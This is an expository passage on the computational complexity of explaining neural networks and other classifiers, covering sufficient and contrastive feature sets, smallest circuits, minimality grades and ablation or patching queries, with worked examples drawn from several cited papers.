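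Bassan and colleagues use this construction with arbitrary whole numbers as weights. Deciding whether some of the numbers add up to a given target is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so the global check, the search for a small global set and the global redundancy query are all coNP-complete. This hardness depends on weights with many digits, because a table of all reachable sums solves subset-sum quickly when the weights are small whole numbers.

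Local redundancy is also hard to check for perceptrons, although the smallest local set is easy to find. In the example with threshold 12¼, the smallest reason for the output on (1, 1, 1, 1) does not include the feature with weight ½. But the features with weights 3, 9 and ½ form another minimal reason, because their weights sum to 12½ and removing any one of them takes the sum below the threshold. Showing that a feature is redundant requires ruling out every minimal reason that contains it, including larger ones that the sorting method does not check, and this is again a subset-sum problem.

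Global necessity avoids the problem because it depends only on the highest and lowest totals the other features can contribute, not on which totals in between are reachable. A feature with positive weight is necessary everywhere if the sum misses the threshold without it when the other features contribute their highest total, and reaches the threshold with it when they contribute their lowest. A perceptron with such a feature outputs that feature's value, or the opposite value if the weight is negative.

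The same reasoning applies to additive models, which statisticians often consider easy to interpret. These models apply a separate function to each feature, and the output depends on whether the sum of the results reaches a threshold. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that if each feature takes its values from a short fixed list, the local check and the local minimum query take polynomial time, whatever the functions are, because one can find the extremes of each function by trying every value of its feature. Global redundancy is coNP-complete, as it is for perceptrons.

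If the features are continuous and the functions are smooth curves made of cubic pieces, global redundancy can also be solved in polynomial time. The other features' total can then take every value between its lowest and highest, so checking those two extremes is enough. The problem is harder with finitely many inputs because the total can skip values.

The functions can also be neural networks, each with a single feature as input. With continuous inputs, even the local check is then coNP-complete, because finding the largest output of a deep network with one input is already hard. But Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz show that, because the model is additive, a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems is enough to answer the minimum query, which is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for ordinary networks. The solver finds the extremes of each function, and then the features can be sorted as in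 a perceptron.

### Why the smallest global set is easier to find in an MLP

The local minimum query for an MLP is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete because its two quantifiers alternate. The global version is only coNP-complete, one level lower, even though it has the same form and its set must work for every input. It is easier because there is no real choice of set to make.

A network that computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and ignores $x_3$ has different minimal sufficient sets locally and globally. On the input (1, 1, 0), fixing either of the first two features forces the output to be 1, so there are two minimal reasons, {1} and {2}. If $x_2 = 0$, however, flipping $x_1$ changes the output, so a globally sufficient set must contain feature 1, and for the same reason it must contain feature 2. Feature 3 never affects the output, so the only minimal global set is {1, 2}.

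Every function has exactly one minimal globally sufficient set of features, which is also the smallest. It consists of the features on which the output depends, where the output depends on a feature if flipping it changes the output on at least one input. A globally sufficient set must contain every such feature, because a set that omits one fails on that input. These features are also enough, because if two inputs agree on all of them, we can turn the first input into the second by changing the remaining features one at a time, and no step changes the output. Bassan and colleagues prove uniqueness differently, by showing that the features shared by two globally sufficient sets also form a globally sufficient set.

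A single input can have a vast number of minimal reasons. If a network outputs the majority of five features and the input is all ones, any three features held at 1 guarantee a majority, and no two do. The input therefore has ten minimal reasons, one for each choice of three features. For a majority of 101 features, there are about $2 \times 10^{29}$. Bassan and colleagues use a similar function to show that the number of minimal reasons for one input can grow in proportion to $2^n/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. Globally, a majority network has one minimal set, which contains all its features, because each feature decides the output on some inputs.

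Uniqueness also gives a short proof when the answer to the global query is "no". To show that no set of at most $k$ features is globally sufficient, we only need to list $k + 1$ features, each with an input on which flipping it changes the output. Checking the list takes $2(k + 1)$ forward passes. The local query has no comparable proof, because showing that no small reason exists requires ruling out every small set separately. Circuits inside a network also lack this uniqueness, since two neurons can be interchangeable, and either can be removed if the other is kept.

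Checking whether a feature is redundant is also harder locally than globally. A feature is globally redundant exactly when the output doesn't depend on it, so a single input where flipping the feature changes the output disproves the claim. Local redundancy means that the feature appears in no minimal reason for a given input. Even confirming that one set is a reason takes a coNP query, so the local problem rises to $\Pi_2^p$.

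The local versions of the check, minimum and redundancy queries are harder for networks with hidden layers than for perceptrons, but the global versions are coNP-complete for both. Linear models therefore lose much of their interpretability advantage when an explanation has to hold for every input.

### Removing features one at a time

A simple greedy algorithm finds minimal sufficient sets. It starts with all the features and goes through them in some order, removing each one if those left would still be sufficient. The result is minimal because adding features to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, so a feature that couldn't be removed from a larger set can't be removed later from a smaller one.

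For the network that computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and the input (1, 1, 0), an algorithm that considers the features in the order 1, 2, 3 removes feature 1, has to keep feature 2 and removes feature 3, which leaves {2}. The order 2, 1, 3 leaves {1}. These sets have the same size, but the order can also affect the size. If a network computes "$x_1$, or all of $x_2$ to $x_{100}$" and the input is all ones, considering feature 1 first leaves the other 99 features, while considering it last leaves only feature 1. Globally, the order makes no difference because there is only one minimal set.

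Each step requires one check, which for an MLP is one call to a verifier. For a black-and-white image with 784 pixels, 784 calls yield either the smallest global set or one minimal set for a given image, which may be much larger than the smallest. Bassan and colleagues point out that the smallest local set cannot be found this way. If a polynomial number of verifier calls were always enough to find it, $\Sigma_2^p$ would equal a class that most theorists believe is strictly smaller.

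The global calls can also run in parallel, because the algorithm can check whether the output depends on one feature without knowing which other features it has kept. But each call is harder, because the verifier has to compare two copies of the network whose inputs differ in one feature, with no fixed values to narrow the search.

Researchers often limit the local check to a region. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines sufficient explanations in which the free features may vary only within a small ball around the input, and uses verifiers to find minimal sets. A set that passes can still fail further away, so the guarantee is weaker, though often closer to what a user wants to know about one image. The restriction does not lower the worst-case complexity of finding the smallest set. According to *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*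 (2025), the minimum query remains $\Sigma_2^p$-complete within a bounded region, for both discrete and continuous features.

### Hitting every contrastive reason

A set of features is a contrastive reason for an input if changing only those features can flip the output. A set $S$ is sufficient, meaning that holding it fixed settles the output, exactly when the features outside $S$ are not a contrastive reason. This is the case exactly when $S$ shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason for that input. Computer scientists call such a set a hitting set.

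Bassan and colleagues extend this duality to global explanations. A set of features is globally sufficient if it hits (shares at least one feature with) every contrastive reason for every input. A set that hits every sufficient reason for every input is a global contrastive reason, meaning that for any input, some change to the set's features flips the output.

Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard in general, because it includes vertex cover as the special case in which every set to be hit has two members, the endpoints of an edge. But for global sufficiency the problem is trivial once the contrastive reasons are known. If changing several features together flips the output, then changing them one at a time must also flip it at some step. The feature changed at that step is by itself a contrastive reason for the input just before it. Only the sets with one member therefore matter,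 and the smallest hitting set is their union.

To illustrate the duality, Bassan and colleagues suppose that the contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. The set {2, 4} hits all three, meaning it shares at least one feature with each. No function can have only these contrastive reasons if all combinations of features are possible, because some single-feature sets would also have to be contrastive reasons.

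Global contrastive reasons have no such shortcut, and there can be several minimal ones. In a parity check on two features, flipping either feature always changes the output, so {1} and {2} are both minimal global contrastive reasons, whereas the only minimal globally sufficient set is {1, 2}.

### Decision trees

For a tree, the local check follows every branch that agrees with the fixed features and compares the outputs at the leaves. Finding the smallest local set is still NP-complete, because there can be exponentially many candidate sets.

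The global check compares leaves two at a time. A set of features is not globally sufficient if two inputs can agree on the set but reach leaves with different outputs. This can happen when no feature in the set has one value on the path to the first leaf and the other value on the path to the second. A tree with 1,000 leaves has 499,500 pairs, so the check is fast, and the greedy algorithm needs only one check per feature to find the smallest globally sufficient set.

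Bassan and colleagues claim these results for decision diagrams in general, but their algorithm treats each leaf as the end of a single path. If branches merge, exponentially many paths can lead to the same leaf, so the argument covers only trees.

The local redundancy result has the opposite limitation, since the query is coNP-complete for diagrams but easy for trees. Each leaf with the opposite output gives a set of features, those whose values on its path differ from the input. The sets that contain no smaller set are the minimal contrastive reasons for that input. By the duality, a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to one of these minimal sets. Redundancy therefore takes polynomial time for trees both locally and globally. Of the gaps between local and global in the table, only the one for the smallest set also holds for trees.

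### When some combinations of features never occur

The results so far assume that every combination of feature values is a possible input. For images, nearly all combinations are noise. A set of pixels may therefore determine the output on every realistic image and still not count as sufficient, because the output changes on some unrealistic ones.

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, add a second model $\pi$ that outputs 1 for inputs that count and 0 for all others. A set $S$ is then sufficient if

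$$\forall z:\quad \pi(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x).$$

This condition is easier to satisfy, so the reasons can be smaller, but they can also be much harder to find. If an MLP determines which inputs count, the local minimum query rises from polynomial time to $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for a perceptron, and from NP-complete to $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for a decision diagram. Finding the smallest change that flips the output rises from polynomial time to NP-complete for both models.

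The proof uses an $f$ that outputs 1 on the given input and 0 on every other, which even a perceptron can do. A set of features then settles the output exactly when $\pi$ rejects every other input that agrees with the given one on those features. This is a sufficient-reason query about $\pi$, so explaining $f$ is as hard as explaining $\pi$, even though $f$ is the simpler model.

If $f$ is an MLP, the complexity class stays the same, because one larger MLP can combine $f$ and $\pi$. A single perceptron can't combine them in general. Amir and colleagues show that finding the smallest change for a perceptron becomes NP-complete even if $\pi$ is only another perceptron. One perceptron can bound a weighted sum from above and the other from below, which forces the sum to equal a target exactly, as in subset-sum.

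These results are local, but restricting the inputs also affects the global queries. The argument for uniqueness no longer holds, because turning one input into another by changing one feature at a time may pass through inputs that never occur. For instance, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the network outputs $x_1$, then {1} and {2} are both minimal global sets.

Choosing between sets can then become a hard problem in its own right. Suppose a network outputs 1 if any of its six features is 1, and the only possible inputs are 000000, 110000, 011100 and 000111. The output is 0 for the first input and 1 for the others, so a globally sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each of {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. The smallest such sets are {1, 4}, {2, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6}. If all 64 inputs were possible, the only sufficient set would be all six features. Any hitting-set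 problem can be written in this form, so finding the smallest globally sufficient set is NP-hard even if the possible inputs fit on a short list.

### Settling the output most of the time

A feature that matters on a single odd input belongs to the global set as much as one that matters everywhere. The set may therefore contain nearly all the features, which makes it useless as an explanation. *Unifying Formal Explanations* relaxes the requirement and asks for a set that settles the output with probability at least $\delta$. In the local version, the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the others vary at random. The global version averages over $x$ as well:

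$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\Pr_z\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big)\big] \ge \delta.$$

When $\delta$ is below 1, the minimal global set is no longer unique. For a majority of three features with all inputs equally likely, $v$ is 0.5 for the empty set, 0.625 for one feature and 0.75 for two, so if $\delta = 0.7$, each of the three pairs is a minimal global set. The paper shows that the number of such sets can again grow in proportion to $2^n/\sqrt{n}$.

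The global version still has an advantage, because fixing more features never lowers $v$. Locally, fixing a feature can make the output less certain. For example, a network that computes "not $x_1$, or $x_2$" outputs 1 on the input (1, 1), as it does on three of the four possible inputs. Fixing nothing therefore preserves the output with probability 0.75, but fixing $x_1 = 1$ lowers that probability to 0.5. The global average rises from 0.625 to 0.75 when $x_1$ is fixed. Fixing a feature splits the inputs into smaller groups, and two inputs drawn from the same group give the same output at least as often on average as before the split, even if they do so less often in some groups.

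The greedy algorithm stops when removing any single feature would push the value below $\delta$. If removing features never raises the value, no proper subset of the remaining features can reach $\delta$, so the result is minimal. Otherwise, the algorithm can stop at a large set that contains a much smaller one that also reaches $\delta$.

Computing these probabilities over all inputs is a counting problem and hard for neural networks, so the paper also considers probabilities taken from a fixed dataset. Finding a minimal global set then takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, but finding a minimal local set remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. Even for a single decision tree with independent features, the local query is NP-hard, while the global one takes polynomial time.

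The positive "global" result for neural networks applies only to averages over a finite list of recorded inputs. A feature set with a value of 1 therefore settles the output on that dataset but may fail on other inputs. Proving that it never fails still takes a coNP query.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* also gives guarantees for approximating the smallest set, not just finding a minimal one. For a fixed dataset and independent features, a greedy algorithm finds a global contrastive set whose size is at most the smallest possible size times a factor proportional to the logarithm of the dataset's size. For sufficient sets, the factor also depends on how unevenly the features contribute to $v$. For local sets, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP. Independence is a strong assumption, since neighbouring pixels are rarely independent, and neither are a person's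 age and income.

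## The smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output

A sufficient circuit is a subset of a network's neurons, with the connections among them, that gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are set to zero. The circuit receives the full input, whereas a sufficient reason keeps the whole network and the values of only some input features. Setting the missing neurons to values other than zero leads to different queries. Adolfi and colleagues measure a circuit's size by its number of neurons, including the input and output neurons, which every circuit has to keep. Researchers look for small circuits because they are short descriptions of how a network does something.

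For sufficient reasons, finding a small set was harder for one input than for all inputs. For circuits it is the other way round, as this comparison for MLPs shows:

| Query | Features, local | Features, global | Circuits, local | Circuits, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Is some set of at most $k$ sufficient? | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | coNP-complete | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

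### Checking a given circuit

Checking whether a circuit reproduces the network's output on one input takes two forward passes, one through the network and one through the circuit. Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for the output is coNP-complete, because those features must guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. The circuit check involves only one case, because the input and the set of neurons are both fixed.

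Checking whether a circuit matches the network on every input is in coNP, because a single input where their outputs differ disproves the match. It is also coNP-hard, which follows from the hardness of deciding whether a neuron ever fires. Suppose a neuron $v$ fires on some input exactly when a given formula is satisfiable, and add an output neuron that outputs 1 when $v$ fires and 0 otherwise. The circuit without $v$ always outputs 0, so it matches the network on every input exactly when $v$ never fires.

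### Choosing neurons for one input

Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some circuit of at most a given size matches the network on one given input. The query is in NP because the circuit is the witness. The hardness proof starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph contains $k$ nodes that all have edges to each other.

The proof turns the graph into a network with four layers. The first layer is a single input neuron. The second has one neuron per node, which copies the input. The third has one neuron per edge, which computes $\max(0,\, u + v - 1)$ from the neurons $u$ and $v$ for its two ends, so it fires only if both do. The output neuron adds up the edge neurons and outputs 1 if

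$$\sum_{\text{edges}} e \;-\; \Big(\frac{k(k-1)}{2} - 1\Big) > 0.$$

A clique of $k$ nodes has $k(k-1)/2$ edges, so the output is 1 exactly when at least that many edge neurons fire.

A graph with nodes A, B, C and D and every possible edge except CD has 5 edges, so the network has 1 + 4 + 5 + 1 = 11 neurons. Looking for a triangle means setting $k = 3$, which makes the output neuron subtract 2. On the input 1, all five edge neurons fire, the sum is 5 − 2 = 3 and the network outputs 1.

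The circuit for the triangle ABC contains the input neuron, the neurons for A, B and C, those for AB, AC and BC, and the output neuron. That makes 8 neurons, and the output is still 1 because 3 − 2 = 1. A circuit of 8 neurons can work only if the graph has a triangle. Besides the input and output neurons, at least three edge neurons have to fire, which leaves room for at most three node neurons. Three nodes have three edges among them only if they form a triangle. If the graph were a square, with four nodes and four edges, any three edges would touch all four nodes, and the smallest circuit would have 9 neurons.

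(If a graph has too few edges for any clique of size $k$, the whole network outputs 0 and the construction no longer works, but then the answer is "no" anyway.)

This network has only one feature, and the query fixes it at 1, so all the difficulty comes from choosing the neurons. The global query is also NP-hard on this network, even when the feature can only be 0 or 1, because the only other input to check is 0, on which no node or edge neuron fires and every circuit outputs 0, as the network does.

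Networks with a single hidden layer and one output are an exception. On a given input, each hidden neuron adds a fixed amount to the output sum. The smallest circuit can therefore be found by ranking the neurons by how far they move the sum toward the correct side of the threshold, then keeping only as many of the top ones as are needed to reproduce the output. A similar sort finds the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron. The method fails with a second hidden layer because a neuron's contribution then depends on which other neurons are present. An edge neuron, for instance, contributes nothing unless both of its ends are also in the circuit.

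### Choosing neurons for all inputs

If the circuit has to match on every input, the query has two alternating quantifiers:

$$\exists\, C\;\; \forall x:\quad C(x) = M(x),$$

where $M$ is the network and $C$ ranges over circuits of the permitted size. For a network with a handful of yes-or-no features this is still in NP, because we can run a proposed circuit on every input. Without a limit on the number of features, Adolfi and colleagues show, the query is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. They think this gap between the local and the global query partly explains why some circuits look right on a dataset and fail elsewhere.

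The proof uses a problem about formulas that join several terms by OR, where each term joins up to three literals by AND. The formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true under every assignment, and the problem is to decide whether some $k$ of its terms already form a tautology by themselves. For example, these four terms together cover every assignment:

- $x$ and $y$
- $x$ and not $y$
- not $x$
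- $y$

Only the second term is true when $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, and only the third is true when both variables are 0, so both terms have to stay. That leaves the assignment where both variables are 1, which either the first or the fourth term covers. There are therefore two smallest tautologies, each with three terms.

The network for this formula has 16 neurons. Two take the variables as input, and four represent $x$, not $x$, $y$ and not $y$. Each term has an AND neuron, which connects to the output neuron through a second neuron. The formula is a tautology, so the network outputs 1 on every input.

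The remaining neuron is a guard, which adds up the four literal neurons and subtracts 1. Exactly two of the four fire on any input, so the guard's value is 1. If a circuit leaves out a literal neuron, only one fires on some inputs and the guard's value drops to 0. The second neuron of each term fires only if both its AND neuron and the guard fire, so the output is 0 whenever the guard's value is 0. A circuit that matches the network on every input must therefore keep the guard and all four literal neurons, which leaves only the choice of which terms to keep.

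Each term adds two neurons, so the smallest circuit has 14. In general, a formula with $n$ variables and $T$ terms gives a network of $3n + 2T + 2$ neurons, and some $k$ of the terms form a tautology exactly when a circuit of $3n + 2k + 2$ neurons matches the network on every input. After choosing a set of terms, one must still show that they cover all assignments, and this second step puts the query above NP.

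### Why the same search was easier for features

A network has exactly one smallest globally sufficient set of features if every combination of feature values can occur, because we can test each feature separately. But it can have more than one smallest circuit. The graph with nodes A to D contains two triangles, ABC and ABD, and each gives an 8-neuron circuit that matches the network on both possible inputs. The two circuits share five neurons: the input neuron, A, B, AB and the output neuron. On their own, these five give the wrong output on the input 1, because one edge neuron isn't enough to reach the threshold.

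*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies which input features a fixed system could do without and still make all the same decisions. A set of features is sufficient if any two inputs that agree on it give the same output. The paper proves that the features shared by two sufficient sets $I$ and $J$ are also sufficient, so there is only one minimal sufficient set. Suppose two inputs $s$ and $s'$ agree on the shared features. Let $t$ be a third input that takes the features in $I$ from $s$ and all the others from $s'$. Then $t$ agrees with $s$ on $I$ and with $s'$ on $J$, so all three inputs give the same output. This proof doesn't apply to circuits, because two circuits are two different networks, and the neurons they share may compute something else once the others are removed.

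If some combinations of features never occur, the splice can fail for features too. Simas proves that finding a small enough set of features is then $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, if a logical circuit specifies which combinations are possible. So once there are several candidate sets to choose from, finding a small set of features is in the same complexity class as finding a small neural circuit.

An experiment with a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits shows the difference. Simas divided each image into 16 blocks, each with one of four brightness levels. On 510 held-out images, the smallest set of blocks that determines the tree's prediction has 11 blocks, and there are five such sets. Across all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) combinations of brightness levels, the smallest set has 15 blocks, and there is only one.

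### Four grades of minimality

When several circuits match the network, "minimal" can mean different things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades, using a toy network with two inputs and six components whose outputs are combined by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The components compute

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

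Equal components cancel in pairs, so the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs $x_2$ on all four inputs. Of the 64 possible sets of components, 16 are faithful. Two of these, $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$, have no component in common. The second is faithful because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$.

| Grade | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Circuits in the toy network |
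|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | 1 |

The circuit $\{v_1, v_6\}$ is quasi-minimal because it no longer reproduces the network's output without $v_1$, but it isn't locally minimal, since $v_6$ contributes nothing. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel each other and can be removed together. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is subset-minimal but twice as large as $\{v_1\}$, the only cardinally minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues use $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ as their example of the weakest grade of minimality, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five components changes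 the output.

The usual greedy algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component after another. In the toy network it can remove only $v_6$, whatever order it follows, so it ends with five components when one would be enough. Further passes through the components don't help. Hadad and colleagues prove that repeating the passes until no more components can be removed always produces a locally minimal circuit, and that the number of tests grows at most with the square of the number of components. They also show that in infinitely many cases the resulting circuit is not subset-minimal.

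For features, one greedy pass was enough to find a minimal set, because adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. Circuits don't always have this property. In the toy network, $\{v_1\}$ is faithful, but adding $v_2$ changes the output to $x_1 \oplus x_2$. If the condition for faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful, one greedy pass finds a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues identify conditions of this kind for circuits that have to agree with the network, up to a tolerance, everywhere in a ball around an input.

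Even in a monotonic network, a greedy search may miss the smallest circuit. The 11-neuron clique network is monotonic because all its connection weights are positive or zero. A subset-minimal circuit keeps three edge neurons and the nodes they touch. Of the ten ways to pick three of the five edges, two form triangles and give circuits of 8 neurons, while the other eight give circuits of 9. A greedy search that starts by removing the wrong edge can end with a 9-neuron circuit.

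Hadad and colleagues find the smallest circuit under a monotonic condition by using the same duality with hitting sets that connects sufficient and contrastive reasons. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest circuit is then the smallest set that hits every blocking set, meaning that it shares at least one component with each. Their algorithm first collects small blocking sets, then computes the smallest set that hits all those found so far. If this set is faithful, it is the smallest circuit. Otherwise, its size is still a lower bound on the smallest circuit's size.

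### How many circuits a trained network contains

The networks so far were built by hand, and a trained network might in principle have only one circuit that works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They first trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR on zeros and ones with a little random noise. They then listed every circuit that can be made by removing neurons or single connections, and ran each one on validation data.

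Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each one, Méloux and colleagues also looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the observed activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different logical procedures for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that track the intermediate steps. Both procedures fitted the same network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

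As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30 percent of the components. Training a network with three neurons per hidden layer on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, presumably because less of the network was idle. The effect levelled off after four gates.

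An exhaustive search isn't possible in a network of realistic size, but Méloux and colleagues could search part of one. They trained a network with 784 inputs to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and searched its last layers, which have only three neurons each before the output. These layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of them is a valid circuit of the whole network when joined to all the earlier layers.

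Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues. They doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account of the computation. They also consider that uniqueness may not matter, for example if a circuit only has to predict the network's behaviour or help control it. Their networks are tiny, and they leave open whether large language models have the same problem, though they think the burden of proof is on anyone who expects it to disappear.

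All these circuits passed a test on a finite list of inputs, so the result concerns the local query in the wider sense. If valid circuits are this common, a heuristic search is more likely to find one, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be the smallest.

### Small circuits, rough answers and counting

Restricting the search to shallow networks and small circuits probably does not make it manageable. The clique network has four layers, one input, one output and no connection weight larger than 1, and the size of the circuit depends only on $k$. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that the query is W[1]-hard with respect to all these quantities together, both for one input and for all inputs. An algorithm like the one for vertex cover is therefore unlikely.

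Trying every set of 20 hidden neurons in a network with 1,000 means running about $3.4 \times 10^{41}$ circuits. For any fixed circuit size, the number of circuits grows polynomially with the size of the network, but the exponent increases with that circuit size.

The exponential growth can be confined to the total number of neurons, but only trivially. A network with $n$ neurons has at most $2^n$ circuits, and trying them all takes $2^n$ times a polynomial. The 11-neuron network has 9 hidden neurons and so 512 circuits. The global version must also run each circuit on every input, but the input neurons are included in $n$, so the growth still depends only on $n$. Limiting depth and width together also works, because the two limits cap the number of neurons.

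Accepting a circuit that is slightly too large doesn't help much either. For any graph, we can build a network with one input neuron, a neuron for each node and an output neuron for each edge. An output neuron outputs 1 if the neuron for at least one end of its edge fires. When the input is 1, every output is 1, and a circuit reproduces these outputs exactly when its node neurons form a vertex cover. In the graph with nodes A to D, no single node touches all five edges, but A and B together do, so the smallest circuit has 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 of the 10 neurons.

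An algorithm that could get within any chosen percentage of the smallest circuit's size could do the same for the smallest vertex cover in graphs where no node has more than a fixed number of edges, which is already NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues reach this conclusion with a longer construction that has a single output. It needs the additional rule that every neuron in a circuit receives a connection from another neuron in it, because NOT neurons would otherwise output 1 with nothing connected to them. The version with several outputs doesn't need this rule. Neither argument alone rules out an algorithm that guarantees a circuit at most twice the smallest size, for example.

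Finding a circuit guaranteed to have at most $c$ extra neurons is also intractable. If we place $c + 1$ copies of a network side by side and find a circuit of the whole with at most $c$ extra neurons, at least one copy has none, which gives us the smallest circuit for the original network. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out fast algorithms that are wrong on only a few cases, fast algorithms that are right with high probability, and algorithms that are always right and usually fast.

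Another way to judge a search in advance would be to count the circuits that meet its criteria. If there are many, a heuristic may find one by luck. In the clique network, each triangle corresponds to exactly one circuit of 8 neurons, so counting the circuits is equivalent to counting the triangles. For general $k$, it is equivalent to counting $k$-cliques, which is #P-hard. Adolfi and colleagues show that counting sufficient circuits is #P-hard in both the local and the global version, and that small depth or few inputs don't make it easier.

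### Settling for one breaking point

Only the weakest of the four grades has a fast algorithm. For a given input, Adolfi and colleagues ask for a circuit that produces the network's output and for one neuron in it, the breaking point, whose removal stops the circuit from producing that output. The circuit may contain any number of unnecessary neurons.

The algorithm puts the neurons in some order and forms a series of circuits by removing the first neuron, then the first two, and so on until none are left. The whole network gives the right output and the empty circuit doesn't, so somewhere in the series a working circuit is followed by one that fails. Binary search finds such a place by testing the circuit halfway between a known success and a known failure, then repeating this on whichever half still starts with a success and ends with a failure. This works even if the series switches between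 success and failure several times. A network with a million neurons needs about 20 tests.

The order of removal greatly affects the size of the circuit the search returns. Suppose we remove the hidden neurons of the 11-neuron network in the order D, AD, BD, C and then the rest. Removing the first four breaks the output, but removing the first two or three doesn't, so the search returns the 8-neuron triangle circuit with C as its breaking point. If the order starts with A, B, C and D instead, removing the first four, the first two or even just A breaks the output, so the search returns the whole network with A as the breaking point. Both answers are correct, but Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights or gradients to choose an order that favours small circuits.

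Adolfi and colleagues think that popular circuit-finding methods actually solve the problem of finding quasi-minimal circuits. Their example is ACDC, an algorithm published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, which goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each one if doing so has a small enough effect on the network's behaviour. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimum circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this explains both its successes and three common complaints about such methods: the circuits fail on new inputs, contain unnecessary parts and vary a great deal with the task and the settings. They base this interpretation on other people's experiments and did not test it themselves.

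Hadad and colleagues show that when a greedy pass first fails to remove a component, the circuit is quasi-minimal. Later removals can make that component dispensable, so the pass may end at a circuit that is not quasi-minimal. Repeated passes give a stronger guarantee, a locally minimal circuit, and still take only polynomial time for a given input. Adolfi and colleagues list the complexity for subset-minimal circuits of any size as an open problem, even for one input.

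They also leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a quasi-minimal circuit that matches the network on every input. The binary search would still work, but each test would require a verifier to solve a coNP problem instead of running a forward pass. Such a circuit always exists if removing everything changes the output on at least one input, so a hardness proof can't take the usual route of showing that it is hard to tell whether a solution exists.

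## Which neurons change the output when removed or replaced

A sufficient circuit can produce the network's output on its own, but the network may not depend on it, because other neurons may be able to produce the same output. To find out what a network depends on, researchers switch off some neurons or overwrite their values, leave the rest in place and see whether the output changes.

Testing one neuron on one input takes one forward pass, so testing each of 10,000 neurons takes 10,000 passes. These tests miss redundant neurons. If either of two neurons is enough to drive the output, the output changes only when both are removed. Testing every pair takes about 50 million passes, and testing every set of five takes about $8 \times 10^{17}$. At a million passes a second, the pairs take 50 seconds and the sets of five take about 26,000 years.

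Adolfi and colleagues classify several queries about such interventions for MLPs:

| Query | One given input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a set of at most $k$ neurons that changes the output when removed, fixed or overwritten? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Is there a set of at most $k$ neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
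| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a given set $H$? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in $\Pi_2^p$ |
| Do at least $k$ neurons respond only to a given concept? | P, for listed inputs | open |

### Removing, fixing and copying values

The first row of the table covers three interventions on a network that is processing an input $x$:

- **Ablation** sets the chosen neurons to zero. The query is whether some set of at most $k$ neurons changes the output this way.
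- **Clamping** fixes the chosen neurons at a given value, such as 1, and the query is again whether the output changes.
- **Patching** gives the chosen neurons the values they have on another input $y$. The query is whether the output on $x$ becomes the output on $y$.

Ablation is often criticized because zero is an arbitrary value that a neuron might never take in normal use, and patching addresses this. The two methods can also give different results for the same neuron, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows. Suppose the sign of a sum decides the output, and two components each contribute −½ to it on $x$ and 1 on $y$. On $x$ the sum is −1. Removing one component leaves −½, which has the same sign. Patching one component with its value from $y$ gives 1 − ½ = ½, which flips the output. Ablation only removes the component's contribution on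 $x$, while patching also adds its contribution on $y$.

### Why a single input is already hard

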